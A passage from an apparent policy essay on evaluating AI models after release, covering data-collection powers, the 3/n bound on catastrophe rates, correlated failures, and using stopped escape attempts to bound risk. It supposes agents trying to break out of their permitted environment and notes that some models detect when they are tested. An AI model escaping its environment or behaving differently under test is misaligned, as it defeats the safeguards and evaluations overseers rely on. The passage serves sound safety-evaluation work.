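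Governments can cut the cost by using powers they already have. Stein and colleagues mention Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office compel businesses to supply data, so a survey of AI use would not need a new agency. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, which is a reason to collect a levy and let the public body spend it.

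The objection is much stronger for small developers. A company with 100,000 users has too few to run this study, whatever its budget. It makes more sense to require a full assessment only for major changes to products with many millions of users, and to let smaller firms report usage and incidents to a shared database.

### Catastrophes that nobody can study afterwards

Evaluating a release after the fact is no use if the first clear evidence of harm is a disaster, such as a model helping someone to start a pandemic. An uneventful record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each use has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n uses is

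(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be three in a million. If the company then ran a billion tasks a year, this would allow for 3,000 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the reason lies in other knowledge about the model and not in the clean record.

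Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes independence. A million copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and all of them may behave well until someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. A million ordinary conversations may therefore provide hardly any evidence about a determined attacker. If we count each release as one trial, 20 releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a 14% chance of one at the next release.

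Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence because they are more common. Suppose agents try to break out of their permitted environment ten times in a million tasks, and a safeguard stops them every time. The company can estimate the rate of attempts fairly well, at between about five and 18 per million. It can then test the safeguard before release with 3,000 staged attempts. If the safeguard stops all of them, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate at no more than about one in 1,000. Combining the two upper limits gives

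18/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 56 million

This limit, from the same million tasks plus 3,000 tests, is far lower than three in a million. But it holds only if the staged attempts resemble real ones, which is uncertain because some models can detect when they are being tested. It also covers only the route to disaster that the company thought of. For risks with no near misses to count, such as a model's first use in a biological attack, protection depends almost entirely on prior testing and restrictions on access.

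The estimate also depends on someone recording near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, so an escape attempt that a safeguard stopped would normally go unreported. Laws in California and New York cover some deception by a model before anyone is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.
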